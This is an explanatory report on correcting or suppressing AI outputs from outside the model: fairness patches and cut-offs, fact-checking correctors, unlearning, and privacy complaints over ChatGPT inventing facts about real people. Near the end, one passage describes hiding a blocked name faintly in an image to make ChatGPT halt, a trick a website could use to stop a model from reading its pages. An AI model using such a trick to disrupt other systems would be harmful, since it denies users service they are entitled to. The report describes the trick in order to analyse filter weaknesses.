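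In Reyes's case, the subgroup could be payroll applicants whose CVs mention wage administration, and h could classify them as qualified if they list at least two years of it. The employer would test this patch on old CVs that recruiters had already assessed. If many of those CVs contained the phrase "no wage administration duties", the patch would do badly and fail the check.

But the bar makes it harder to correct errors that affect small groups. If only 0.5% of applicants use the phrase, even a perfect patch can lower total error by at most half a percentage point, so it would fail a one-point bar however badly the tool treated those applicants. The employer could set a lower bar, but it would need more data to tell a small improvement from chance.

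How much data depends on how many patches people try. Take one patch, fixed in advance, that corrects 15% of the subgroup's results and spoils 5%. With 10,000 held-out applicants, 1,000 of them in the subgroup, the employer could measure the improvement to within about three percentage points. If people keep submitting patches against the same data, some will eventually pass by chance. Globus-Harris and colleagues limit this by revealing only whether each patch passed, and they prove that the check is reliable if the number of held-out cases n is large enough:

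n ≥ 65 ln(2U/δ) / ε³

Here U is the number of submissions, δ the accepted risk of failure and ε the improvement the check must not miss. For 100 submissions, a 5% risk and an improvement of one percentage point, n is about 540 million. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real data would usually require a smaller n. Even so, an employer with a few thousand old CVs should test a handful of well-chosen patches rather than hundreds.

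Globus-Harris and colleagues claim that the process ends either at the best possible model or at a point where participants can find no further improvement. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), a review of such programmes, overstates this by describing the framework as guaranteed to reach the best possible model. Globus-Harris and colleagues also point out that held-out data can't expose a mistake that the data share. If the old CVs include nobody who trained abroad, or omit the one fact that would predict success, every patch may pass and the problem will remain.

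### How much is lost by correcting afterwards

A supplier can build a fairness requirement into a model's training, but a customer can only correct the model's outputs. Researchers have disagreed for years about how much this disadvantages the customer.

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows that correcting a model's outputs afterwards can give very bad results. In one version of its main example, recast here for recruitment, half of all applicants are qualified. Group membership correctly predicts whether an applicant is qualified in 95% of cases, and holding a certain certificate does so in 90%. A tool that returns only yes or no, and makes as few mistakes as possible, will use group membership and ignore the certificate. Because its output then depends only on the applicant's group, the only way to equalise the error rates afterwards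 is to treat everyone alike, which gives the wrong answer half the time. A tool that used only the certificate would have had equal error rates for both groups and been wrong only 10% of the time.

The result depends heavily on what the tool returns. If it had calculated the best probability from group membership and the certificate, members of the favoured group would get 99% with the certificate and 68% without it, and members of the other group would get 32% and 1%. With cut-offs of 80% for the favoured group and 20% for the other, the employer would invite exactly the people who hold the certificate, and reach the same 10% error. Woodworth and colleagues give a further example in which this correction fails. A model designed to use very few inputs may ignore the certificate even when it returns a probability, and no later correction can then recover the missing information.

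Hardt and colleagues had already proved, more encouragingly, that if a score is close to the best possible score from all the inputs, the best group cut-offs perform nearly as well as the best fair rule of any kind. The extra loss is at most 2√2 times the distance between the two scores, where distance means the largest difference in the share of people above any cut-off, within any group and outcome. This guarantee is fairly weak, since a distance of 0.05 gives a limit of about 0.14, or 14 percentage points if the loss is the error rate. The dispute therefore depends on how close real scores are to the best possible one.

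*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) compares group cut-offs, applied after training, with methods that alter the data or the training process to equalise error rates. Hardt is also a co-author of the cut-off method. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly US census records, some with ordinary training and others with the competing methods. Earlier comparisons had often been unfair because the competing methods started from better models or met looser fairness requirements. Cruz and Hardt therefore first gave every model the group cut-offs that maximised its accuracy, with no fairness requirement, and chose the most accurate model. They then applied group cut-offs to that model at every level of fairness requirement. On the census tasks, it matched or beat all the others, and the counterexamples of Woodworth and colleagues did not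 seem to arise.

This is strong evidence for tabular data, but Cruz and Hardt did not test text or images, and a CV is text. They also advise starting from the best available model, whereas a customer starts from the one it has licensed, which may be considerably worse.

*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) extends the approach to closed language models that sort text into categories, which is closer to the employer's situation. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) extends it by letting the user change the balance between fairness and accuracy. This is done by estimating new group cut-offs, which takes much less computation than retraining.

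Customers who adjust cut-offs to equalise selection rates between groups can widen the gap instead. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (September 2026), Narla applied a widely used tool for this purpose to eight evaluations, including lending, criminal justice and education. The tool narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it had been below five points. Narla is a single independent researcher and four cases are very few, but it is plausible that adjusting a nearly equal system mostly adds noise.

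Narla traced the tool's five failures on large gaps to avoidable mistakes. Four involved groups with fewer than 30 test records, and in one of these the test set contained only one Native American defendant. In the fifth, the tool chose its cut-offs using the model's training data, and the gap grew from 23.5 to 36.3 points. When it used held-out data instead, the gap shrank to 0.7 points.

Equal rates can also hide a worse result. In Narla's consumer lending data, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After correction the rates were nearly equal, because the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter. Only 20% actually defaulted. (Part of the change came from a new target for accuracy, which the comparison did not separate from the fairness requirement.)

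McConvey and colleagues found similar trouble when they applied six corrections to their recalibrated student scores. Before correction, the model predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic ones. One method relabels borderline cases in favour of a disadvantaged group. Their version treated the smallest group, international students, as disadvantaged, which widened the gap from 16 points to about 21. When they set it to favour domestic students, the gap fell to 8.6 points, but the corrected predictions missed more struggling domestic students.

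Another method did bring the two rates close together, but it flagged about half of all students as at risk, including half of the international students who went on to succeed. McConvey and colleagues call it "fairness theatre" when the figures on a dashboard converge while students face the same errors as before, or worse ones. Their evidence comes from one college and a substitute model, so the exact rates may not carry over to a real vendor's system, but the mistake about group size easily could.

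### When the law forbids the correction

In the United States, the law can forbid an employer to use separate cut-offs even when they are technically sound. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991, now 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l), bars employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It makes no exception for adjustments that reduce error or help a disadvantaged group.

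Congress was responding to "race norming". Under the government's General Aptitude Test Battery, a test for matching people to jobs, officials had converted each score to a percentile within the applicant's own racial or ethnic group. A committee of the National Academies had recommended that score adjustments, possibly including within-group percentiles, keep a role in the system, but Congress banned them.

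If groups A and B are women and men, the ban rules out the method in the middle row of the table above, assuming that the tool's score counts as the result of an employment-related test. Employers might argue that a score computed from a CV is not a test, but relying on that would be risky. The words "otherwise alter the results" are broad enough to cover recalibrating women's and men's scores separately, or applying a patch only to women. The ban covers only employment. Other laws apply to colleges and lenders, and banks have further rules on adjusting a model's output.

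The employer cannot ignore the gap either. The federal Uniform Guidelines on employee selection, published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, treat a procedure with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group as discriminatory unless the employer can justify it. Narla explains that under the four-fifths rule, a common test, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. At a cut-off of 70, the employer invites 100 of 300 applicants from group A and 75 of 300 from group B, so group B's selection rate is 75% of group A's, below the 80% threshold.

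Lowering the cut-off to 62 for everyone raises the ratio to 92% (bottom row of the table). The ban on different cut-offs does not apply because there is only one. This adds 75 interviews compared with a cut-off of 70, 30 of them with qualified applicants. It works only if the employer uses a pass mark, since an employer that ranks applicants and takes the top 50 has no fixed cut-off to lower. Ranking may also need more justification. According to the version of the guidelines printed by the EEOC (2000), the federal agency for equal employment, evidence good enough for a pass mark may not be good enough for ranking.

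The employer can also use corrections that do not depend on anyone's group. The patch for wage administration would apply to every applicant who used the phrase. *CAFP* (2026) describes a more general method, which queries a model with each value of a protected attribute and averages the results. The employer could submit each CV once with a typical woman's name and once with a typical man's, and average the scores. This should be easier to defend than separate cut-offs because everyone would go through the same procedure, though a court could still disagree. Averaging would remove the effect of the name, but not of a women's college, a career break or anything else in the CV from which a model can infer an applicant's sex.

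## How can generated text be corrected from outside the model?

A summary contains several claims, and a correction has to fix the false ones without changing the others. A customer can supply the right facts in advance, check claims against a source, or have a second model, called a corrector model, rewrite the draft. Other methods need control over generation or access to the model's internal states.

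Suppose the employer has added the instruction "Treat wage administration as payroll experience", and Dana Reyes's new summary reads: "Eight years of payroll experience. Supervised four clerks. Has used payroll software." Her CV lists two jobs in wage administration, from September 2016 to August 2019 and from September 2021 to August 2024, six years in total. The tool probably counted from the first date to the last, including the two years between the jobs.

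### Supplying the facts in the input

The employer could calculate the total itself by collecting the dates of each job on its application form and using a short program to add up the time. It could then give the tool the line "Payroll experience: 6 years" with the CV. The model would only have to copy the number, and the employer would not need a second model. But the model may still fail to use the line, and a packaged tool may not accept it.

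In *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, Candussio (2026) had a model draft an answer, comment on whether it was right, and then choose a final answer, with the relevant passages supplied at every stage. On multiple-choice questions that required combining several passages, this worked better than both ordinary answers and a single prompt for step-by-step reasoning. The conditions were favourable because Candussio had selected passages known to be relevant. The employer likewise knows which text is relevant for facts in the CV, but not for a question such as whether a foreign diploma is equivalent to a local one.

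### Checking each claim against a source

*FactCorrector* has a critic that checks the generator's draft (here, the recruitment tool's summary) for errors and a refiner that rewrites it. The critic splits the text into single claims and replaces pronouns with names so that each claim can stand alone. It then retrieves passages that may be relevant to each claim. A language model classifies each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it, and a probability calculation combines these classifications.

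Every claim starts at 50%. In a simplified version of the calculation, suppose that the CV is 99% likely to be right about Reyes's dates and that the judging model is 90% confident that they contradict "eight years". If the CV is wrong, the claim stays at 50%. The probability that the claim is true is then

0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.104

The critic labels a claim true above 50%, false below 50%, and unverified at exactly 50%. For Reyes's summary, the result might be:

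| Claim | Evidence in the CV | Critic's label | Refiner's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight years of payroll experience | Two jobs of three years each | False | Changes "eight" to "six" |
| Supervised four clerks | "Led a team of four clerks" | True | None |
| Has used payroll software | Names a program without describing it | Unverified | Deletes the claim |

The critic checks the new version, and the software keeps it only if a larger share of its claims has support. The process repeats until the text reaches a target or stops improving. Reyes's summary now has the right number of years, but it has lost a statement about software that may well have been true. The critic also had to do the same date arithmetic that the tool got wrong, so a program that adds up the dates would be safer for that claim.

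Microsoft offers a similar ready-made corrector, in preview, with a setting for checking summaries against source documents. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* gives an example in which the text lists a product's version as 2.1, the source lists it as 2.2, and the service returns the sentence with 2.2. The employer could likewise supply Reyes's CV as the source. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*, Microsoft stresses that the feature improves agreement with the source documents but does not guarantee a perfect result.

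### How well FactCorrector works

IBM researchers tested *FactCorrector* on 200 answers to general questions from an online forum. In the wider collection, people wrote about half of the answers, and a language model wrote the rest with deliberate errors. The table shows the average share of supported claims before and after correction, with one column for each language model that ran both the correction and the scoring.

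| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Mixtral 8x22B | Granite 4.0 Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78% | 70% | 74% | 62% |
| Rewrite from the model's own knowledge | 95% | 91% | 94% | 72% |
| Rewrite from passages found for the question | 96% | 91% | 86% | 79% |
| CRITIC (searches and revises repeatedly) | 90% | 88% | 86% | 58% |
| RAC (checks each claim against its own passages) | 91% | 86% | 88% | 85% |
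| FactCorrector | 97% | 93% | 93% | 84% |

FactCorrector gained 21 percentage points on average, compared with 17 for a model that simply rewrote the answer from its own knowledge. But FactCorrector also used the scoring method as its critic, so it revised each answer until it passed the same kind of check that was used to grade it. Another reason for caution is that the original answers, shown in the top row, were the same in every column but scored between 62% and 78% depending on which model did the scoring.

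A small study with human judges was less favorable. Across 30 answers, FactCorrector properly corrected 67.4% of false claims but lost 27.7% of true ones. The average answer contained 2.3 false claims and 4.4 true ones, so the system corrected roughly 1.5 false claims and lost 1.2 true ones per answer. A score based on the share of supported claims can hide such losses. If an answer has four true claims and two false ones, deleting both false claims and two true ones raises the score from 67% to 100%. The automatic scores for coverage rose slightly, however, so the refiner probably replaced some of the lost material with new facts.

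A separate test paired each of 100 true claims with one supporting passage and one false passage. Because the claims were true, the corrector should have left them unchanged. FactCorrector returned an equivalent claim in 60% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Models told to rewrite from the supplied passages returned an equivalent claim in only 6% to 29% of cases, which suggests that a corrector should receive a list of specific errors rather than a general request to improve the text.

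The checking requires a lot of computation because the number of model calls grows with the number of claims multiplied by the number of passages. An answer with seven claims and three different passages for each has 21 passages and needs 7 × 21 = 147 comparisons, whereas Reyes's three claims and one CV need about three. The researchers also trained a single corrector model on some 14,000 examples from the same collection, which FactCorrector had corrected. This model needs only one call per answer, but it improved the share of supported claims less than FactCorrector did with all four models.

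### Training a corrector model

The idea of a separate trained corrector is older. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, wrote the probability of a final text y for input x as

p(y|x) = Σ p₀(y₀|x) · p₁(y|y₀, x)

Here p₀ is the generator, y₀ is a possible draft, p₁ is the corrector, and the sum covers every possible draft. Training changes only p₁. Welleck and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem, scored them, and paired worse answers with better ones. They chose pairs for training with a probability that increased with both the improvement in score and the similarity of the two texts:

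P(pair) ∝ exp(α × improvement + β × similarity)

The weights α and β set how much each matters. The corrector learns to improve a draft while keeping most of its wording. A corrector with 1.3 billion parameters raised the share of correct solutions from 49.0% to 73.5% on a mixed set of arithmetic problems, and from 8.6% to 21.3% on harder school mathematics.

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which could be reached only through a text service. The corrector learned from 50,000 examples, each with a question, an answer and a corrected answer. It learned first to copy answers unchanged and then to correct them. After one round of training, the same corrector could work on the outputs of 11 models.

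The seven-billion-parameter corrector raised GPT-4's ratings by about 17% for helpfulness and 27% for harmlessness. It did much less for accuracy. On a test of common misconceptions, all three sizes of the corrector lowered GPT-4's result, by between 0.2% and 1.2%, although the seven-billion version produced an average gain of 4.0% across all 11 models. The corrector had learned what better answers look like but did not check facts against any outside source.

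The employer could train a corrector on CVs, the tool's summaries and recruiters' corrections, if the supplier's contract allows it to use outputs for training. If the input includes the CV, the corrector could learn to check dates and unusual headings. It would need many examples that recruiters had approved without changes, or it might learn that every summary needs editing.

### Restricting what the model can write

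A customer that controls generation can prevent some formatting errors. At each step, the software works out which tokens would keep the output valid, sets the probability of all others to zero, and scales up the valid tokens' probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose the next item must be a number of years, and the model gives "several" a probability of 60%, "8" a probability of 30% and "6" a probability of 10%. If the format allows only numbers, "8" rises to 75% and "6" to 25%, and the output has the right form but is probably still wrong.

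A better format would have fields for each job's title, start date and end date, and an ordinary program would calculate the total. The model could still copy a date wrongly, but a recruiter could easily check each date against the CV. The format should also allow "not stated", because otherwise the model has to invent a date when the CV lacks one.

Where a service accepts token biases, customers can also use them to remove unwanted formatting. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer wants plain structured data without the code markings that models often add around it, and gives two of the unwanted tokens biases of −100 and −99. Some services that don't accept token biases still allow format rules. For example, the 2025 Microsoft page that ruled out biases for reasoning models also listed a tool for constraining responses with a formal grammar.

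A corrector can sometimes replace control over how text is generated. Welleck and colleagues compared the two on a task that required GPT-2, an early language model, to write a sentence containing certain words.

| Method | Required words included | Time per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 91.4% | 0.20 s |
| GPT-2 with a corrector | 94.6% | 0.80 s |
| NeuroLogic (constrained generation) | 97.7% | 2.04 s |
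| NeuroLogic-A* (looks further ahead) | 97.8% | 19.24 s |

Constrained generation was more reliable here but much slower. On a second task, turning data into sentences, the corrector included 98.8% of the required items and outperformed both constrained methods. The constrained methods search among many possible sentences, so their times are a poor estimate of how much simple format rules would slow generation.

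### A trained module on a frozen model

The module in *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (September 2026) requires more access. For every token, it reads the model's final hidden state h, a list of 1,536 numbers from which the model calculates its logits z. The module then adds a correction:

corrected logits = z + s · B · φ(A · h)

A compresses the hidden state to 128 numbers, φ is a fixed curve, and B expands the result into a correction for each of 262,144 tokens. The learned number s controls the strength of the correction and starts near zero. Training includes a penalty for moving the probabilities far from those of the original model. A text-only service gives the customer neither h nor the full set of logits, so the employer could use this method only if it ran a suitable model itself.

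In the paper, Gautam Kishore tested the module on 60 questions about facts, arithmetic and unstated goals. The base model answered 7 correctly. With the module it answered 32, and with LoRA, the trained adapter described earlier, it answered 50. The paper describes 53.3% as the share of errors the module corrected, but that figure is its score on all 60 questions. The module's net gain was 25 correct answers, or 47% of the base model's 53 errors. All 60 questions were also in the training data, and the module scored 43.3% when Kishore reworded them slightly. The results therefore show little about how it would handle new errors.

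The stronger result is that the module did not lower the base model's scores on two tests, while LoRA did. On 200 general-knowledge questions, the base model scored 62.5% both with and without the module, but only 32.0% with LoRA. On a reading test, the score stayed at 72.0% with the module and fell to 55.0% with LoRA. Kishore attributes this to the frozen base model, which has "nothing to forget". That can't be the whole explanation, because LoRA also leaves the stored weights unchanged. One variant of the module that acted on an earlier layer also scored only 13% on a small knowledge test after further training. The penalty and the module's position at the last layer probably matter too.

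The module took about 25 minutes to train on a desktop-class Apple M4 chip. Generating text with it was slow because the software reran the whole text for each new token. At about one second per token, a 60-token summary would take a minute.

### When correction does more harm than good

Correctors can spoil good text, so their value depends on how often the original is wrong. If e is the share of outputs with an error, c the share of those that the corrector fixes, and d the share of good outputs that it damages, its net benefit is ec − (1 − e)d. Correcting everything is worthwhile only if

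e > d / (c + d)

Welleck and colleagues report enough to estimate how often a corrector fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. On the mixed arithmetic problems, their system scored 73.5% when it corrected every answer and 78.2% when it corrected only those already known to be wrong. The 4.7-point difference comes from right answers that the corrector spoiled, which were about 10% of all the originally right answers. It fixed about 57% of the wrong ones. At those rates, correcting every answer raises accuracy only if more than about 14% of the original answers are wrong.

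In *FactCorrector*'s human study, correction does more good than harm only if more than about 29% of the claims are false, assuming that losing a true claim is as bad as leaving a false one. About 34% were false, so the benefit was small by this measure. This threshold also helps explain why *FactCorrector* reports almost no gain on history answers that were already about 89% accurate or better. Rewriting from the model's own knowledge with gpt-oss-120b lowered the share of supported claims by roughly two-fifths.

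Of the employer's 10,000 summaries, 100 are bad. A corrector with the rates from the arithmetic test would fix about 57 of the bad summaries and spoil about 950 of the good ones. If it received only the 288 summaries flagged by the filter in the earlier example, it would fix about 52 and spoil about 19. A current model should do much better than a small one from 2022, but the employer would still gain by having it correct only the summaries flagged as likely errors.

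Even strong models can damage text they were not asked to change. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields. Each model had to make a substantial change and then reverse it, so a perfect model would have restored the original. After one pair of edits, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preserved 96.8% of the content by their measure. After 20 edits, it preserved 80.9%, and GPT 5.4 preserved 71.5%. Newer models may do better, and correcting one number in a three-sentence summary is much easier. But the errors were typically few and severe, so a recruiter could easily miss a serious one.

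The employer can limit the damage by restricting what the corrector may change. *HaloProbe* (2026), a method for correcting image captions, marks each object in a caption that is probably invented. It then instructs an editor model to remove only the marked objects and make any small changes that grammar requires. The model may not follow that instruction, however, so the employer's software should enforce the restriction. It could request a replacement for "Eight years" alone, insert it into the original summary, and keep every other character. When Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for editing files, the results were about six points worse on average, and the models mostly wrote out files instead of making changes with code.

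### Shared blind spots and missing sources

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) points out that when one model both writes and checks a text, the check can repeat the original bias. A model that misreads a heading, for example, may approve its own mistake. A second model from another supplier is more likely to catch the error, though models trained on similar text may share some misunderstandings.

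A separate corrector does not always work better than having a model criticise its own answers. Ji and colleagues compared their seven-billion-parameter corrector with self-criticism and found that GPT-4's helpfulness rose more with self-criticism (27% against 17%), but its harmlessness rose more with the corrector (27% against 15%). Self-criticism lowered the harmlessness of a smaller model, Beaver-7B, by 11.6%. These figures do not measure factual accuracy, so they do not show which method would be better at reading a CV.

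A corrector also needs a source that contains the answer. The news-summarisation paper points out that a corrector relying on one way of finding evidence will miss whatever that method misses. If the program that extracts text from CVs drops the second page, the tool and the corrector will both miss the jobs listed there, and the corrector may delete true statements about them. The employer can reduce this risk by giving the corrector the original file.

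The CV is only Reyes's own account of her career. If she had overstated her time in wage administration, a corrector that used the CV would repeat the overstatement, and a web search would probably find nothing about either job. The employer would have to ask her former employers. For a judgement such as "communicates well", the employer may have no source until it interviews her.

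## Is hiding a wrong output the same as correcting it?

The employer could delete "No payroll experience." from Dana Reyes's summary without replacing it. The summary would no longer contain a false statement about payroll, but it still wouldn't mention her six years of payroll work. A recruiter reading it would probably assume she had none.

Suppression keeps people from seeing an output that the model can still produce, while correction gives them the right answer instead. In the earlier notation, g(x, f(x)) returns nothing under suppression and a true statement under correction, and f stays the same in both. The difference has mattered most in disputes over false statements chatbots have made about real people.

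### The wrong date of birth

In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority about ChatGPT on behalf of a public figure. Fortune (2024) reported that he was Max Schrems, noyb's founder. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for him instead of telling users that it lacked the information.

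Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb, OpenAI refused because it had no way to correct it. OpenAI could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but it could not block the date without blocking other information about him. The complaint also reports that OpenAI invoked its freedom to inform the public about a public figure. This is noyb's version of the correspondence, and OpenAI might describe it differently. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre noted that OpenAI's privacy policy at the time warned that it might be unable to correct every inaccuracy.

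OpenAI's technical argument makes sense for a simple filter. Filtering on Schrems's name blocks every answer about him, while filtering on the wrong date misses other wrong dates and may block true statements about other people born on that day. To block only statements about his date of birth, a filter has to recognise what a sentence means. A second model can do this, though not perfectly, so "difficult to do reliably" might have been a better description than "impossible".

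OpenAI could also have supplied the true date as extra input whenever someone asked about Schrems, just as the employer could supply "Payroll experience: 6 years". But OpenAI would have to check and maintain such facts for everyone who complained.

### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires personal data to be accurate. Under Article 5(1)(d), the organisation responsible for the data must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them rectified and incomplete data completed. Article 15 lets them ask what data an organisation holds about them and where it came from. noyb says OpenAI did not adequately answer a request of this kind either.

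According to noyb, the duty of accuracy applies even when compliance is technically impossible, so nobody may use a system to generate data about people if it can't produce accurate results about them. A taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, similarly rejects technical impossibility as a justification for failing to comply with the GDPR (EDPB, 2024).

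This weakens OpenAI's defence but does not determine which remedy Schrems should get. Article 5 allows erasure as well as rectification and requires reasonable steps, so OpenAI could argue that a block is enough when it can't correct an answer. Its argument about freedom to inform is weaker. The public's interest in true information about Schrems is a good reason not to block his name altogether, but that interest doesn't extend to a wrong date of birth.

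No regulator has settled the question. The Austrian authority tried to broker a settlement of the complaint against OpenAI, then concluded in September 2024 that it could not decide the case alone. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the case to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's list of cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists the complaint as still pending two years and five months after filing.

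The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) describes how OpenAI handles requests to correct false information. OpenAI first verifies that the information concerns the person complaining and that the model produced something false. It then considers case by case whether it can correct the mistake. If it can't, it puts the person's verified information on a "blocklist" to keep it out of ChatGPT's answers. For deletion requests, it also filters the information out of future training data. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that making an existing model "untrain" particular information was not currently feasible.

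The regulators called the blocklist pragmatic but found that it left gaps, mainly because OpenAI does nothing when it can't verify who the information is about. Someone with a common name may therefore get no help. The findings cover GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reports that OpenAI agreed that within six months it would better explain how users can challenge the accuracy of its answers.

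### A murder that never happened

In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure. Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime, but the answer gave his real home town and the right number of sons.

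In its complaint, noyb (2025) asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. Fine-tuning would replace f itself, so this request went beyond adding another filter. noyb also asked for a temporary limit on the processing of Holmen's data, notice to everyone who had received the output, and a fine.

By the time of the complaint, OpenAI had released a new model that could search the web, and ChatGPT no longer described Holmen as a murderer. TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reports noyb's reply that the false information was still in the system. The saved conversation did still exist, but it is harder to say whether the new model would have invented the same story without a web search. Search results are additional input, so they can correct an answer without changing the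 model's tendency to produce the mistake.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission now handles this complaint too, and noyb still listed it as pending 20 months after filing. The regulator may first have to decide whether an invented story counts as personal data. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Meyerdierks and Jansen, 2026) argues that this depends on whether the output appears factual or fictional. The answer about Holmen should count as personal data under that test, because it named him and read like a news report.

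### Taking information out of the model

Deleting Holmen's data from the model might not have prevented the false story. The crime never happened, so the training data is unlikely to have contained any report of it. The model probably generated the story from patterns in reports about other people.

"Machine unlearning" originally meant removing the effect of particular training data from a model, but researchers now also use the term for methods that suppress particular content in a model's outputs. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains why neither removal nor suppression can replace the other.

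An engineer can't delete a person's date of birth from a model the way they would delete a database row, because no single parameter holds it. The surest way to remove it is to delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch. This is extremely expensive for a large model, even if the developer handles many people's requests in one training run. Some methods retrain only part of a model and give the same guarantee. Others adjust the existing parameters and provably produce a model similar to a retrained one, but researchers developed nearly all of these for models that sort inputs into fixed categories, not for models that write text.

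Even full retraining does not guarantee what a model will produce. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and retrains the model. The new model might still draw something that looks like Spiderman by combining what it learned from other pictures. Similarly, a model trained without Holmen's name could still invent a biography of him. It might even be more likely to, since chatbots tend to make things up about people they have little information on.

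After suppression, the model can still produce the content if the filter misses it or someone uses the model without the filter. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, nevertheless treats suppression as more practical than erasure because developers can rarely guarantee full erasure. Suppression can act on the input, the model's internal states or the logits. A customer can usually act on only the input and the finished output.

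The table compares what each remedy would do about Schrems's date of birth.

| Remedy | Who can apply it | What a user would probably see | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the date | The supplier, or a customer for its own users | No date | The filter misses some wordings or blocks too much |
| Supply or insert the true date | The supplier, or a customer for its own users | The true date | The stored fact is wrong, or the model ignores it |
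| Retrain without data about him | The supplier | No date, or a newly invented one | The model also loses true information about him |
| Fine-tune on the true date | The supplier, and a few customers | The true date | A reworded question brings back the mistake, or other answers get worse |

The last row is the remedy noyb requested for Holmen. It might work, but the supplier would have to test much more than one question. Further training can damage other answers, as it did in the small Gemma experiment. A large supplier would presumably do better, but it could not assume that a change made for one man would leave answers about other people unchanged.

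### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. "David Mayer" also triggered the error until OpenAI lifted that block shortly before the article appeared.

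The names caused no problems in OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, or in its test site for developers. This suggests that the filter was part of the ChatGPT app and not the model. A recruitment tool built on the API would have had neither the block nor whatever protection it gave those people. A customer can therefore infer little about its own tool from a supplier's promise that the supplier's app no longer repeats a false claim.

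OpenAI confirmed only part of the explanation. It told the Guardian that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake and kept the name out of responses. It did not answer Ars Technica's questions about the other names. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had in fact exposed the misconduct. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and Ars Technica first noticed the block on his name a few months later, which strongly suggests that his legal threat led to the block.

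For the others, the reason is inferred. Turley, a law professor, had written about a sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT invented about him, but he had not sued and said OpenAI had never contacted him. Mark Walters had sued OpenAI for defamation, yet his name worked normally. A lawsuit was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to get a name on the list. OpenAI later confirmed to the Canadian regulators that it keeps a blocklist, but not why these particular names stopped the app.

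The filter caused problems for everyone who shared a blocked name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student called David Mayer. If 500 people share a name and users mention each equally often, 499 of every 500 blocked answers are about someone other than the person who complained. When a name is common, OpenAI may refuse to act because it can't tell whose information it is, and if it does block the name, it blocks everyone who has it.

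People can also use a blocked name to stop a model deliberately. Riley Goodside, who worked at the AI company Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering inside a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A website could use the same trick to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages. If the recruitment tool had such a filter, it might never summarise a CV that listed a referee with a blocked name, and the applicant would not know why.

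### A label missing since 2015

Suppression can last for years, as it did in Google Photos. In 2015 the app, which sorts pictures by their content, labelled a photo of two Black people "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label. *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (Simonite, Wired, 2018) describes a test with 40,000 pictures. The app could find pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it was blocking those words. *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas* (Grant and Hill, New York Times, 2023) reports that the app still could not find gorillas eight years after the mistake. Google may have changed this since.

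Removing the label prevented a repeat of that particular insult, but it did not by itself make the model any better at recognising Black people. It also removed the label from pictures of actual gorillas, so someone who searches for gorilla pictures from a zoo visit gets no results and may conclude that the pictures are gone.

Google had a reasonable case for keeping the block even if its model improved. Let v be the value of one correct gorilla label, H the harm of putting that label on a person, and q the share of gorilla labels that land on people. Restoring the label does more good than harm only if

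q < v / (v + H)

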